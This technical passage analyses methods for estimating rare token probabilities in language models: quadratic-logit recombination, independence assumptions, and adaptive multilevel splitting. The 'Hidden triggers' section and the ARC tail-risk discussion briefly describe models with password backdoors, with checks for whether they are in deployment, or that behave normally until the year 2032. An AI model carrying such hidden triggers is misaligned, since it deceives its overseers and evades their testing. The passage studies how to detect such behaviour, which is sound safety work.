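The 4.3 billion pairs contain only 65,536 different values of a and 65,536 different remainders. Each remainder appears in 65,536 pairs, so a single unusually favourable one can produce hundreds of hits, and accepted pairs tend to come in clusters. An average over all pairs from two samples is a two-sample U-statistic, whose variance has a standard formula.

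Let Vₐ be the variance of the chance that a given a produces a hit when paired with a random remainder, and let V_b be the corresponding variance for a given remainder. If a and b are independent, the variance of QLD's estimate is

[p(1 − p) + (n − 1)(Vₐ + V_b)] / n².

With n² independent samples, only the first term would be present. The second term comes from pairs that share a part, and it shrinks only in proportion to 1/n. If a alone determines whether a pair is a hit, then Vₐ = p(1 − p) and V_b = 0, and the formula reduces to p(1 − p)/n, which is the variance of naive sampling.

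For an evenly split Gaussian event with p = 10⁻⁷ and n = 65,536, the expected number of accepted pairs is 429. The relative error is about 78%, compared with 1,200% for naive sampling. It would be 4.8% if the pairs were independent, but they share components. Much of the 78% error comes from a few samples that contain an exceptionally large component and so give an estimate that is far too high. Most samples give an estimate that is somewhat too low.

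The effect is stronger for rarer tokens. At p = 10⁻⁹, the expected number of hits is 4.3, and 4.3 billion independent samples would contain none only about 1.4% of the time. Even with a perfectly even split, QLD would find none about 44% of the time and return an estimate of zero.

Hits therefore begin to appear when the sample size reaches p^(−1/2), but a precise estimate needs more samples. If two pairs share the same a, their sums have a correlation of 1/2, and both sums pass the threshold with probability roughly p^(4/3). Vₐ and V_b are therefore each about p^(4/3), which makes the squared relative error about 2p^(−2/3)/n. To keep the relative error constant, n has to grow roughly as p^(−2/3).

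Parulekar and Liu ran QLD five times on each of 264 targets and found much less variation. For every combination of model and input distribution, the median standard deviation of the estimate's base-10 logarithm was at most 0.04, or about 10%. But they computed the activations once for each combination and reused them. If the five runs shared those activations, the variation reflects only the randomised search for d and excludes the method's main source of randomness.

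### Choosing the direction

An even split is hard to achieve because a is a single number and b has the other 511 dimensions. The target's lead over a competitor is a weighted sum of all 512 whitened components, and a direction chosen at random accounts for 1/512 of its variance on average. With that average share, the weights of a and b are about 1 and 22.6, and the formula gives n ≈ p^(−0.92). At p = 10⁻⁹ this means about 190 million samples, only five times fewer than naive sampling needs. For an even split, d must account for half the variance, which is 256 times the average share. Wu makes the same point informally, saying that in a space with k dimensions the direction should be about k/2 times as important as the average one.

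The shortest accepting vector points in a very influential direction, sometimes so influential that the remainder b has no effect on whether the target wins. If the target had only one competitor, the acceptance region would be a half-space and u* would be perpendicular to its boundary. Changing b would then move the activation parallel to the boundary, which wouldn't change the target's lead, so QLD would give the same result as naive sampling. This happens in the four-point example, where the shortest accepting vector is (2, 2). Along that diagonal, the values of a are √2, −√2, √2 and −√2. A hit requires a ≥ 2√2 whatever the remainder is, so the estimate is 0 out of 16. The example gave 1/16 because the split was along an axis, which gives the two parts equal weight.

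With several competitors, u* often lies at a corner where boundaries meet, and b still has some influence. For a competitor whose boundary passes through u*, the weight of a is the distance from the origin to that boundary divided by the length of u*. In the earlier example with the boundaries x = 3 and x + y = 5, u* is (3, 2), which has length 3.61, and the boundaries are 3 and 3.54 from the origin. The weights are 0.83 and 0.98 for a, and 0.55 and 0.20 for b. In the real models, b also helps determine which of the 48,261 competitors the target has to beat on a given prompt.

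The intervals show how well a direction divides the influence between a and the remainder. In the Gaussian case, the lower end ℓⱼ varies across remainders with a standard deviation of √(1 − α²)/α, which is 0 if only a matters, 1 for an even split, and 22.6 for a random direction in 512 dimensions. A researcher can compute this spread from the sample without knowing p.

Wu and Hilton chose the direction by experiment. They also tried Aᵀwₜ, the target's column of the unembedding in whitened coordinates. The target's logit rises fastest in this direction, but the direction doesn't depend on the competitors, whose logits may rise almost as fast. They also tried the average of a standard Gaussian restricted to S, which points towards the typical accepting activation instead of the nearest one. For a single competitor, this average has the same direction as u*.

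They find u* approximately, with a randomised procedure that is simpler than Hildreth's algorithm. Starting from the origin, it repeatedly picks a random competitor that still beats the target and moves the point to that competitor's boundary. Whenever the point enters S during the first 200 steps, the procedure multiplies it by 0.99 to pull it back towards the origin. After that, it returns the first accepting point it reaches. (Parulekar and Liu later corrected an error in the code for this search.)

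### Other ways to divide the activation

Wu says QLD splits the activation into parts of 1 and 511 dimensions because sorting works only on single numbers. Recombination would also work with two parts of 256 dimensions each, which would share the influence roughly evenly without a specially chosen direction, but QLD would then have to test the n² pairs one by one.

Splitting each activation into k parts instead of two would yield nᵏ synthetic activations. If k Gaussian parts share the influence equally, the argument about extremes gives n ≈ p^(−1/k), so with three parts about 1,000 samples would be enough for a first hit at p = 10⁻⁹. All three parts would have to be independent of one another, which is a stronger assumption than QLD makes. The computation would also be slower, because even if one part were a single number, each of the n² combinations of the other two would have its own interval.

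Wu also tried replacing the observed values of one part with a Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance. When a is the part replaced, each remainder contributes the probability Φ(rⱼ) − Φ(ℓⱼ) instead of a count. The estimate can then be positive even when every synthetic activation is far from S, which would prevent the zero estimates that clustering causes. This version did worse than standard QLD in Wu's experiments.

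## When treating activation components as independent is valid

QLD estimates how often the target token would win on recombined activations, which may differ from how often it wins on real prompts. Let a and b be the two parts of one random prompt's whitened activation, and let b′ be the remainder from another random prompt. The true probability is

p = Pr[ad + b is in S],

whereas QLD estimates

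p* = Pr[ad + b′ is in S].

A larger sample brings the estimate closer to p*, which equals p if a and b are independent. p* can also equal p when a and b are dependent, because only the probability of landing in the region S matters, but there is no general reason to expect this.

The case for using QLD has four premises:

1. The sampled prompts represent the input distribution, so the values of a and b that matter occur in the sample at roughly the right frequencies.
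2. Whitening leaves a and b uncorrelated.
3. It is safe to treat uncorrelated parts as independent.
4. Every recombined activation stands for some prompt that the input distribution could produce.

The premise about whitening is much more secure than the others. QLD computes the covariance from the same sample that it recombines, so the correlation within that sample is zero by construction, apart from a small error due to the constant that makes the matrix invertible. A little correlation reappears on new prompts, because 65,536 prompts don't determine a 512 × 512 covariance matrix exactly. Unless the activations are very heavy-tailed, the best linear prediction of a from the 511 dimensions of b has a correlation of about √(511/65,536) ≈ 0.09 with a.

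### Uncorrelated is weaker than independent

Two quantities a and b are uncorrelated if the mean of their product equals the product of their means. This rules out only a linear relationship. They are independent if learning the value of one doesn't change the distribution of the other, so that Pr[a in A and b in B] = Pr[a in A] × Pr[b in B] for all sets A and B.

Recombining components that are uncorrelated but not independent can overestimate or underestimate the true probability. Suppose the four points (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2) are the whole population, and the model emits the target token when the components sum to at least 4. No point qualifies, so the true probability is 0, but recombination along the horizontal axis gives 1/16. Now take a population of eight points, also with uncorrelated components: (2, 2), (2, −2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2), and (0, 0) four times. Only (2, 2)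 qualifies, so the true probability is 1/8, but recombination still gives 1/16.

| Population | True probability | Estimate from recombination |
|---|---|---|
| Four points on the axes | 0 | 1/16 |
| Four corners, and the origin four times | 1/8 | 1/16 |

The estimates agree because, in both populations, each component is 2 a quarter of the time, −2 a quarter of the time, and 0 otherwise. Recombination uses only these distributions and ignores which values occur together. It therefore overestimates the probability in the four-point population, where a and b are never both large, and underestimates it in the eight-point population, where whenever one is large, the other is too.

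The error can be far larger than a factor of two for rare events. Let a be a standard normal variable, and let b equal a or −a depending on a coin toss. Then b is also standard normal and uncorrelated with a, so neither their histograms nor their correlation would reveal that they are dependent. Suppose the model emits the target when a + b > 8. The sum is 2a half the time and 0 otherwise, so the true probability is half of Φ(−4), or 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. Recombination treats a and b as independent and gives Φ(−8/√2), or about 7.7 × 10⁻⁹, which is roughly 2,000 times too low.

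Independence does follow from zero correlation if the whole activation is jointly Gaussian, meaning that every weighted sum of its components is Gaussian. (In the coin-toss example a + b is exactly 0 half the time, so it isn't.) The density of a whitened Gaussian activation is proportional to

exp(−(a² + ‖b‖²)/2) = exp(−a²/2) × exp(−‖b‖²/2),

and a density that splits into a factor for a and a factor for b is what independence means. If activations were jointly Gaussian, though, QLD would have little purpose, because one could calculate the probability from the fitted Gaussian directly. QLD is useful for activations that aren't Gaussian but whose two parts are still nearly independent.

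### What real activations look like

Parulekar and Liu measured the variance of each activation component on held-out prompts, before and after whitening. Whitening made the variances much more even, which removes one effect of the few outlier dimensions with enormous scale. But equal variances don't imply independence, and Parulekar and Liu caution that their measurement doesn't establish it. They add that heavy tails and outliers can survive whitening.

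Heavy tails alone are not a problem for QLD, because it uses the observed values of a and b whatever their distribution. But it can underestimate the probability when a and b share a source of extreme values. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 has activations three times as spread out as the rest, a and b are independent normal variables within each kind of prompt, and the target wins when (a + b)/√2 > 9. The true probability is about 0.001 × Φ(−3) = 1.35 × 10⁻⁶, nearly all of it from the unusual prompts. Recombination pairs most of the unusual values of a with ordinary values of b, and vice versa, so it gives about 5.8 × 10⁻⁸, which is 23 times too low. There is some evidence of a shared scale in the benchmark's models, since Parulekar and Liu had fewer severe underestimates on hexadecimal prompts when they fitted a distribution whose components tend to be extreme together.

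The fixed length of final activations has the opposite effect, because b must be smaller when a is large. The effect is small if the activations are not dominated by a few directions. If whitened activations were spread evenly over a sphere in 512 dimensions, and the event were 6 standard deviations out with a and b contributing equally, recombination would overestimate its probability by a factor of only about 1.4.

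Different kinds of prompt can cause larger overestimates. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 has an a high enough for the target to win with an ordinary remainder, but the remainders of these prompts always favour another token even more strongly. The true probability is 0, but QLD returns about 10⁻⁵ because it pairs those values of a with remainders from other prompts. Parulekar and Liu find that QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. A shared scale would lower the estimates, so some dependence like that in the example probably has a larger effect on the benchmark.

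In one of the benchmark's input distributions, prompts are lists such as "A for American R for Return" that end with a random letter followed by "for". This letter is an obvious shared cause of a and b, since it presumably affects much of the final activation. When QLD combines a from a prompt ending in "V for" with b from one ending in "Q for", the result may resemble neither prompt's activation. One could recombine activations only among prompts with the same final letter. With 26 equally common letters, this would reduce the number of pairs from 4.3 billion to about 165 million, still far more than the 65,536 original activations.

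Splitting the points into groups gives the correct probability in both small populations. In the eight-point population, the groups are the corners and the origin. Among the corners, a and b are independent, so recombination gives 1/4, and because the corners make up half the population, the overall estimate is 1/8. In the four-point population, the groups are the horizontal points and the vertical points, and the estimate is 0. In a real model, it is hard to know which groups to use.

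### The plateau with larger samples

The most direct evidence that dependence harms QLD comes from running it with more prompts. When Wu and Hilton used many more than the standard 65,536, QLD's performance improved but levelled off while still worse than that of their prompt-search methods. They conclude that the independence assumption limits its performance. An uneven split between a and b makes the estimate noisy, but this noise should vanish as the sample grows, whereas the gap between p* and p remains.

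The conclusion is reasonable, but there is some doubt about the size of the gap. Wu and Hilton ran the experiment before Parulekar and Liu corrected the search for the shortest accepting vector. The old code classified some satisfied constraints near a boundary as violated, and the correction improved QLD's results. A wrong direction changes the split and therefore the noise, and it can also change how strongly a and b depend on each other. With the corrected code, the results might level off at a different point. The plateau probably wouldn't disappear, since a and b would have to be almost independent along the new direction.

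Slow convergence can also look like a plateau. Wu and Hilton don't say how large their samples were, so part of the remaining error for the rarest tokens may be noise that a larger sample would remove.

A researcher can also look for dependence without knowing any true probabilities. They can add a constant to the target's logit, large enough that the target wins on about one sampled prompt in 1,000. Counting then gives about 66 hits, with a relative error of around 12%. QLD can estimate the same probability by recombination, because the enlarged region where the target wins remains convex. If the two estimates disagree by a factor of five, a and b are clearly dependent. Agreement is weaker evidence of independence, since the dependence may appear only at more extreme values.

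### Independence as a default

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) offers a more general defence. It proposes estimating Pr[A and B] as Pr[A] × Pr[B] when nothing is known about how A and B are related, and revising the estimate if someone notices a connection. Without such knowledge, there is no more reason to guess a positive correlation than a negative one. The paper doesn't claim that quantities are usually independent.

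The paper's main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random integer up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, there would be about N/(ln N)² twin prime pairs up to N. They aren't quite independent, because if x is an odd prime then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by only about 30%, and the corrected estimate agrees with numerical evidence.

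The same reasoning fails for x and x + 1. It again predicts about N/(ln N)² prime pairs and assigns probability 1 to there being infinitely many, but one of any two consecutive integers is even, so (2, 3) is the only pair. Christiano and colleagues therefore distinguish chance from the possibility of overlooking a connection, and the calculated probabilities account only for chance. Similarly, if repeated runs of QLD give similar estimates, the sampling noise is small, but the runs could all share the same error from treating dependent components as independent.

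Hash functions show why the presumption is attractive despite this risk. Wu and Hilton imagine a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, which is 256 bits that look random. Searching for a prompt that produces one particular hash is computationally infeasible, but treating the output bits as independent and unbiased immediately gives a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶. Christiano and colleagues think that small revisions to such an estimate are easy to justify, but that an argument for changing it to something like 2⁻¹²⁸ would be a major advance in cryptanalysis.

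Independence is harder to justify for QLD than in either example, because the relation between a and b is partly known. The sample contains 65,536 observed pairs, and QLD discards the pairing. The best defense is that for a rare token, none of these pairs falls in the region where the model emits the token, so the estimate needs some assumption about how a and b are related there. That justifies independence as a starting point, but any dependence visible in the sample should still change the estimate.

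How it should change is an open problem. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a general estimator of this kind should have, such as giving consistent answers for sums and ignoring irrelevant arguments, but they know of no estimator with all six. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. QLD falls short of this on the benchmark, at least informally, because anyone who has seen its results can predict that it will overestimate the probabilities of the rarest tokens.

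### Common causes

The most serious objection to multiplying probabilities is that a single hidden cause can make many unlikely things happen together. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, a 2024 post from ARC, suggests identifying internal patterns that together imply catastrophic behaviour, measuring how often each is active, and combining the results using the presumption of independence. If there are 20 such patterns, each active on one prompt in 100, the product is 10⁻⁴⁰. But the patterns might all check for the same fact, such as whether the model is really in deployment. If one prompt in a million activates all 20, the true probability is at least 10⁻⁶, and the product is too low by a factor of at least 10³⁴.

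Ordinary statistics would not reveal the problem. These rare prompts hardly affect how often each check succeeds, and they give any two checks a correlation of only about 0.0001. With 65,536 prompts, random noise in a measured correlation is about 0.004, which is about 40 times larger.

QLD is less exposed to this error because it splits the activation only once, into a and b. Recombination leaves each b intact, so it also preserves the dependence between the 20 checks if they are all in b. Suppose instead that the target needs an unusual a and an unusual b, each with probability p, and that they always occur together. The true probability is p, but QLD's estimate is p². If p is 10⁻⁵, QLD estimates 10⁻¹⁰, and splitting the activation into three parts could give 10⁻¹⁵. This is a strong reason not to use more than two parts, even though more parts would reduce the number of samples needed for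 a first hit.

If the dependence has a common cause, calculating separately for each value of that cause can correct the estimate. Christiano and colleagues credit this idea to the mathematician Terence Tao, who proposed in 2012 that obviously correlated events should be treated as independent once the source of the correlation is accounted for. ARC's post applies the idea to logical formulas. Suppose a formula has 30 variables and 100 clauses, each requiring at least one of three variables to be true. A random assignment satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, so treating the clauses as independent gives (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. But having many true variables makes every clause more likely to be satisfied. Treating the clauses as independent only among assignments with the same number of true variables, then averaging over that number, gives about 0.007. This is more than 4,000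 times higher, and it is the correct average over formulas with randomly chosen clauses.

Here, what the clauses have in common is visible in the formula, but in a trained network someone has to discover the common cause first. Christiano and colleagues give a small example of a logic circuit that outputs 1 when exactly one of two gates is on. Treating all gates as independent gives a 30/64 probability that the output is 1, but the true probability is 2/8 because the two gates share an input and often agree. The circuit has only three inputs, so anyone can find the mistake by checking all eight cases, but the same mistake is much harder to find in a language model.

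### Activations that no prompt produces

If a and b were exactly independent, any value of a could occur with any value of b. This is almost certainly not true of real activations. Each prompt determines both parts, and there are finitely many prompts, so most activations that combine a from one prompt with b from another probably match no prompt exactly.

A recombined activation that no prompt produces isn't necessarily a problem, because it can stand for real ones nearby, just as a smooth curve can describe the heights of a finite number of people. The estimate goes wrong if recombination puts too much or too little probability in S overall. Parulekar and Liu still consider the gap between activations and prompts a fundamental limitation of activation-space methods, including their own. In the worst case, S contains many plausible-looking activations, but no prompt produces any of them.

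ARC's post describes a more damaging version of the problem. A network may compute the same fact twice and act differently if the results disagree. The two results always agree on real inputs, but a model of the activations that treats them as independent will assign some probability to disagreement, so it can predict behaviour that never occurs. QLD partly avoids this because it recombines activations after the last layer, when the network has finished any such checks and only the unembedding remains.

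Requiring every modelled activation to correspond to a real input would rule out some reasonable estimates. Suppose a function has N possible inputs, and there is a 50% chance that it returns 1 on exactly one of them and a 50% chance that it always returns 0. If finding out which is the case is computationally infeasible, a sensible estimate of the probability of a 1 is 1/(2N). But a method restricted to activations that real inputs produce could give a positive estimate only if the special input existed, so in practice it would usually have to return 0. A method therefore has to allow some impossible activations to make reasonable estimates in such cases, and QLD does not need every recombined activation to correspond to a prompt.

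### Hidden triggers

QLD needs the sample to contain the component values that together produce the rare token. It therefore suits tokens that require two moderately unusual values at once, but not tokens that require a single very unusual one.

A password is the clearest example of the second kind. Suppose a model emits the target token whenever four particular tokens appear in four particular positions, and each position has 100 equally likely tokens. The password then appears in one prompt in 100 million, and a sample of 65,536 prompts has about a 0.07% chance of including it. If each correct token raises the target's logit a little, an activation method can extrapolate from the hundreds of sampled prompts that have one correct token in a given position. But if the model responds only when all four tokens are correct, the final activations on other prompts may contain no information about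 the password.

In that case, improving the splitting or the whitening cannot help. A second model that lacked the password mechanism but was otherwise identical would have the same unembedding and compute the same final activation on every sampled prompt. Any method that uses only these must give both models the same estimate, although one emits the target on at least one prompt in 100 million and the other may never emit it. Even if the mechanism left a faint trace in the sampled activations, it would not help much. Whitening stretches a nearly constant direction until its variance is 1, which could place the password's activation thousands of standard deviations from anything in the sample.

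Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If the input distribution contains no prompts that look like 2032, the true probability is 0, and an estimate of 0 is correct but gives no warning of the change in behavior. ARC's post suggests widening the distribution by adding noise or by having other AI systems modify the prompts. The wider distribution may still leave out a trigger that testers can't construct, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that the model's designers, or the model itself, expect someone to solve later.

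Wu and Hilton didn't plant any triggers in their benchmark, so good performance on it would be weak evidence of good performance on deliberately hidden behaviour. The mechanism that recognises a password is in the model's weights even if no sampled prompt activates it, but QLD uses only the unembedding weights.

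## Sampling from a fitted activation distribution: multilevel splitting

QLD can only recombine values that occurred in the sample. Another approach is to fit an explicit distribution to the activations, called the activation prior, and estimate how much of its probability lies in the acceptance region. No simple formula gives this probability for a region with 48,261 boundaries in 512 dimensions. Drawing vectors from the prior and counting those in the region would have the same problem as naive sampling. Multilevel splitting avoids this problem by approaching the region in stages. Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), which Parulekar and Liu introduced in July 2026, applies this method to a language model's activations.

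### A small probability as a product of larger ones

Write Δ(u) for the logit gap from GLD at a whitened activation u, with the target left out of the maximum, so that the model emits the target when this margin is above 0. Choose thresholds L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = 0. An activation whose margin reaches 0 has also passed every lower threshold, so

Pr[Δ ≥ 0] = Pr[Δ ≥ L₁] × Pr[Δ ≥ L₂ | Δ ≥ L₁] × … × Pr[Δ ≥ 0 | Δ ≥ L_{K−1}].

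If the thresholds are close enough together, every factor is large enough to estimate by counting. The algorithm keeps a population of vectors, called particles. At each stage it discards the particles below the next threshold and copies the survivors to restore the population. It then moves the copies at random without letting them fall below the threshold.

The number of stages grows only with the logarithm of the rarity. If 40% of the particles survive each stage, a probability of 10⁻⁸ takes

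ln(10⁻⁸) / ln(0.4) ≈ 20.1

stages. After 20 stages the product is 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, and about 91% of the particles then pass the final threshold at 0. A token a thousand times rarer needs only seven or eight more stages.

With N independent particles at each stage, the squared relative error of the product is approximately the sum of (1 − pₖ)/(N pₖ) over the stages, where pₖ is the stage's survival probability. For an event with probability 1%, direct counting gives a squared relative error of 99/N, two stages of 10% each give 18/N, and stages of 50% and 2% give 50/N. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (Cérou and Guyader, 2014) explains that stages with equal survival probabilities are best. With 20 stages of 40% and 2,000 particles at each stage, the relative error is about 12%.

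Nobody knows in advance which thresholds would make the stages equal, so the adaptive version sets each one from the current particles. To keep 40% of 2,000 particles, it uses the 800th-highest margin as the threshold. Cérou and Guyader prove that with enough particles, the adaptive version is as precise as using the best fixed thresholds.

### Earlier uses on neural networks

Splitting dates from the 1950s, when Kahn and Harris used it to study the transmission of physical particles. Engineers call the adaptive version subset simulation. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) brought splitting to neural networks, using it to estimate how often a random input makes a network violate a required property.

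Webb and colleagues first tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide, using 500 properties that formal verification had already proved or disproved. Of these, 172 can be violated, and splitting found a violation of each one in about three seconds. Naive sampling with ten billion inputs took about three minutes and missed the eight rarest violations. They then estimated how often small random changes to an image alter a classifier's answer. The two methods agreed where the event was common enough for naive sampling to check. Splitting needed more moves per stage to reach the same accuracy on images with more pixels. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, later used splitting to test whether a network's failure probability is below a critical level.

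These methods move a particle by changing the input slightly, which is easy with pixel values. Prompt tokens are discrete, and replacing even one can change the logits a great deal. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, solve this by generating prompts from a Gaussian vector. A fixed rule turns the vector into a list of points in another model's embedding space and replaces each point with the nearest token. Splitting then moves the vector. Every particle corresponds to an actual prompt, and the Gaussian defines the input distribution, so no distribution has to be fitted. However, the probabilities apply only to these artificial prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in deployment. GA-AMLS works with any input distribution that a researcher can sample from, but it has to approximate the distribution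 of the resulting activations.

### GA-AMLS step by step

For one target token, the method works as follows:

1. Run the model on 65,536 prompts from the input distribution and record each activation h just before the final normalisation. Compute the mean μ and covariance of these activations and whiten them, so that h = Au + μ.
2. Take 2,000 of the whitened activations as the starting particles.
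3. Compute each particle's margin Δ(u) by converting u back to h, normalising it and applying the unembedding.
4. Set the next threshold at the 60th percentile of the margins, or at 0 if that percentile is above 0.
5. Multiply the running estimate, which starts at 1, by the fraction of particles at or above the threshold.
6. Draw 2,000 particles with replacement from the survivors. With 800 survivors, each gets 2.5 copies on average, and about 8% get none.
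7. Propose 900 random moves for each particle in turn, rejecting any that would take it below the threshold.
8. Return to step 3, unless the threshold has reached 0. The running estimate is then the final estimate.

The method runs the whole model only in step 1, and all target tokens for the same model and input distribution share the resulting activations. Each proposed move after that needs only the final normalisation and the unembedding, but there are 1.8 million proposals per stage, so GA-AMLS takes far more computation than QLD.

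Multilevel splitting improves on direct sampling only when the event is rare enough. At a probability of 10⁻⁸, splitting makes about 38 million proposals, and the same number of direct draws from the prior would contain 0.4 hits on average. At 10⁻⁵, it makes about 23 million proposals, and that many direct draws would contain about 230 hits, for a relative error of 7%. Splitting with 2,000 particles would have an error of about 10% at this probability even under ideal conditions, so direct sampling would do at least as well.

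GA-AMLS can't return a zero estimate, because every factor in the product is positive. But if no activation leads to the target token, as with the unargmaxable tokens that Grivas and colleagues studied, the thresholds never reach 0 and the loop never ends. Webb and colleagues faced the same problem with properties that no input violates, so their version stops and returns 0 once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum. The published pseudocode for GA-AMLS has no such rule, though a user could add one.

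### How the particles move

The moves have to spread the copies out in such a way that the particles follow the activation prior, restricted to vectors above the current threshold. GA-AMLS uses the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, which proposes a move and then decides whether to accept it. If π is the density of the prior and η is a step size, the proposal is

u′ = u + η ∇log π(u) + √(2η) ξ,

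where ξ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. The middle term, the drift, pulls the particle towards typical activations. For the Student-t prior that Parulekar and Liu use, the drift in coordinate j is −6uⱼ/(5 + uⱼ²), multiplied by η. This pull is strongest at a distance of about 2.2 from the centre and weakens further out. At uⱼ = 10 it is 0.57, compared with 10 for a Gaussian prior, so a coordinate can remain extreme for much longer.

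The "gradient" in the method's name refers to this drift, which depends only on the prior, not on the target token. The particles get closer to the acceptance region because each stage discards the ones with the lowest margins.

If Δ(u′) is below the current threshold, the algorithm rejects the proposal and the particle stays where it is. Otherwise it accepts the proposal with probability

min(1, [π(u′) q(u | u′)] / [π(u) q(u′ | u)]),

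where q(u′ | u) is the probability density of proposing u′ from u. The ratio of the two π values favours moves to denser parts of the prior. The ratio of the q values corrects for the drift, which makes some moves easier to propose than their reverses. With this rule, a particle that moved for long enough would visit each part of the allowed region in proportion to its probability under the prior.

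The step size η starts at 0.001, so the random term initially moves a particle a total distance of about 1 across the 512 coordinates. Very small steps explore slowly, and large ones are mostly rejected. For the first 126 of the 900 moves, the algorithm adjusts η to bring the acceptance rate towards 57%, the theoretical optimum in high dimensions. It then fixes η, because adjusting it indefinitely could distort the distribution.

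Parulekar and Liu also tried an ordinary random walk, which has no drift. Even with 1,500 moves per stage instead of 750, its loss in the tuning runs was typically about twice as high. A more elaborate Langevin method that adapts its steps to the particle's position improved the results too little to justify the extra computation.

### The activation prior

The default prior treats the 512 whitened coordinates as independent and gives each a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, centre 0 and scale 1:

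π(u) ∝ ∏ⱼ (1 + uⱼ²/5)⁻³.

The recorded activations determine only the mean and covariance used for whitening. The shape of the prior is the same for every model and input distribution. Parulekar and Liu chose it using 100 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, which are common enough to check by naive sampling. A developer could therefore repeat the tuning without knowing the probability of any rare token. But the tail shape, chosen using tokens with probabilities of at least 10⁻⁵, must also be accurate for tokens with probabilities of 10⁻⁹.

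The prior is more spread out than the data, because each of its coordinates has variance 5/3, while whitening gives the data variance 1. Typical vectors from the prior have a length of about 29, compared with about 22.6 for real whitened activations. The final normalisation doesn't cancel the difference, because the prior stretches activations away from their mean μ, not from the origin.

For a boundary at distance 5 along a single coordinate, the excess variance only triples the tail probability, to 0.0021. The effect is much larger if the target's lead over a competitor depends equally on all 512 coordinates. Their separate tails then mostly average out, so the total is close to a Gaussian with variance 5/3. It exceeds 5 with probability about 6 × 10⁻⁵, roughly 200 times the probability for a Gaussian with variance 1. The same Student-t prior with each coordinate rescaled to variance 1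 would give less than 5 × 10⁻⁷, so nearly all the extra probability in such directions comes from the variance rather than the shape of the tail.

The independence assumption also makes the estimate depend on an arbitrary choice of whitening, because whitening fixes the coordinates only up to a rotation. Rotating a standard Gaussian leaves it unchanged, but this prior has heavier tails along its axes than between them. A boundary at distance 5 has a tail probability of 0.0021 if it lies along an axis and about 6 × 10⁻⁵ if it lies in a direction that weights all coordinates equally.

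For the same reason, the shortest accepting vector may no longer be the most likely one. If two coordinates must sum to at least 10, the shortest solution is (5, 5). Under the Student-t prior, (10, 0) and (0, 10) each have about five times the density of (5, 5), because one very extreme coordinate is more likely than two moderately extreme ones.

GA-AMLS assumes more independence than QLD in one respect, because QLD keeps each remainder intact. GA-AMLS's particles start as real activations, but after enough moves they follow the prior and lose any dependence the originals had. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge that the method still assumes independence, but argue that it has the advantage of making the assumption explicit and replaceable. A better description of the activations can replace the prior without changing the rest of the algorithm.

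### What is unbiased

Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, prove that the probability estimate is unbiased for any number of particles. The proof assumes that the new particles at each stage are drawn independently from the exact conditional distribution and that the scores vary continuously. Real implementations copy the surviving particles and move each copy a limited number of times, which introduces some bias. Bréhier and colleagues note that this bias fades as the number of moves grows.

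For GA-AMLS, the "true probability" in this theorem is the probability that a vector drawn from the activation prior lies in the acceptance region. It equals p only if real activations lie in that region with the same probability. More particles and more moves bring the estimate closer to the probability under the prior, even if that is a thousand times lower than p. Some of the activations that contribute to this probability may not correspond to any prompt.

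Starting from real activations causes a smaller discrepancy. The first factor is then the share of real activations above the first threshold, and the later factors come from the prior. If 40% of real activations but only 30% of the prior lie above that threshold, the average estimate is 4/3 of the prior's tail probability. To rely less on the prior, one could estimate the product of the first seven factors by counting real activations, since about 107 of the 65,536 recorded activations should remain after seven stages that each keep 40%. Only the later factors would then have to come from the prior.

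Splitting can also give an unbiased estimate of the real probability if the moves come from the real distribution. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) does this for a different problem, in which the prompt is fixed and the answer is random. The method copies some partly written answers and discards others, and the language model continues the ones that remain, so no fitted distribution is needed.

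### Testing the sampler

When GA-AMLS gives a wrong estimate, either the particles did not follow the prior or the prior did not match the activations. Parulekar and Liu ran several tests to find out which.

They first ran the method five times on each of 264 targets. Of these, 240 ranged from common to rare tokens across ten combinations of model and input distribution, and the other 24 had the largest underestimates in the three combinations where underestimation was most frequent. In each combination, the median standard deviation of the estimate's base-10 logarithm across runs was between 0.00 and 0.10, which corresponds to an error of at most about 26%. The ideal error of 12% corresponds to 0.05, so the sampling noise is about as small as the theory predicts. The errors varied far more between tokens, with standard deviations of 0.7 to 3.1 on the same scale, and run-to-run noise accounted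 for at most 1.2% of the total variance.

Five runs could still give similar estimates because the particles got stuck in the same way each time. The acceptance rates didn't help detect this, since they stayed close to the intended 57% even in runs whose final estimates were much too low. In a few representative runs, Parulekar and Liu also found that a particle's margin took about 9 to 13 moves to lose its correlation with earlier values, so 900 moves give roughly 70 to 100 independent values of the margin.

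These results make slow movement an unlikely explanation for the worst errors but don't rule it out. A particle's margin can vary quickly while it stays in one part of the allowed region. The heavy-tailed prior can create separate pockets of high density, such as those around (10, 0) and (0, 10), and a particle might rarely cross between them. A stronger test would start one set of runs from the prior and another from real activations, since both should give the same later factors if 900 moves are enough.

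GA-AMLS keeps 40% of the particles at each stage, a survival rate worth checking because it may bias the estimates. Webb and colleagues kept 10% because keeping 25% or 50% biased their estimates for the rarer events. That bias was small compared with the differences between properties, and it may not carry over to activations. But at 40%, GA-AMLS takes about 20 stages to reach 10⁻⁸, instead of 8 at 10%, so small errors have more chances to accumulate.

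### Testing the prior

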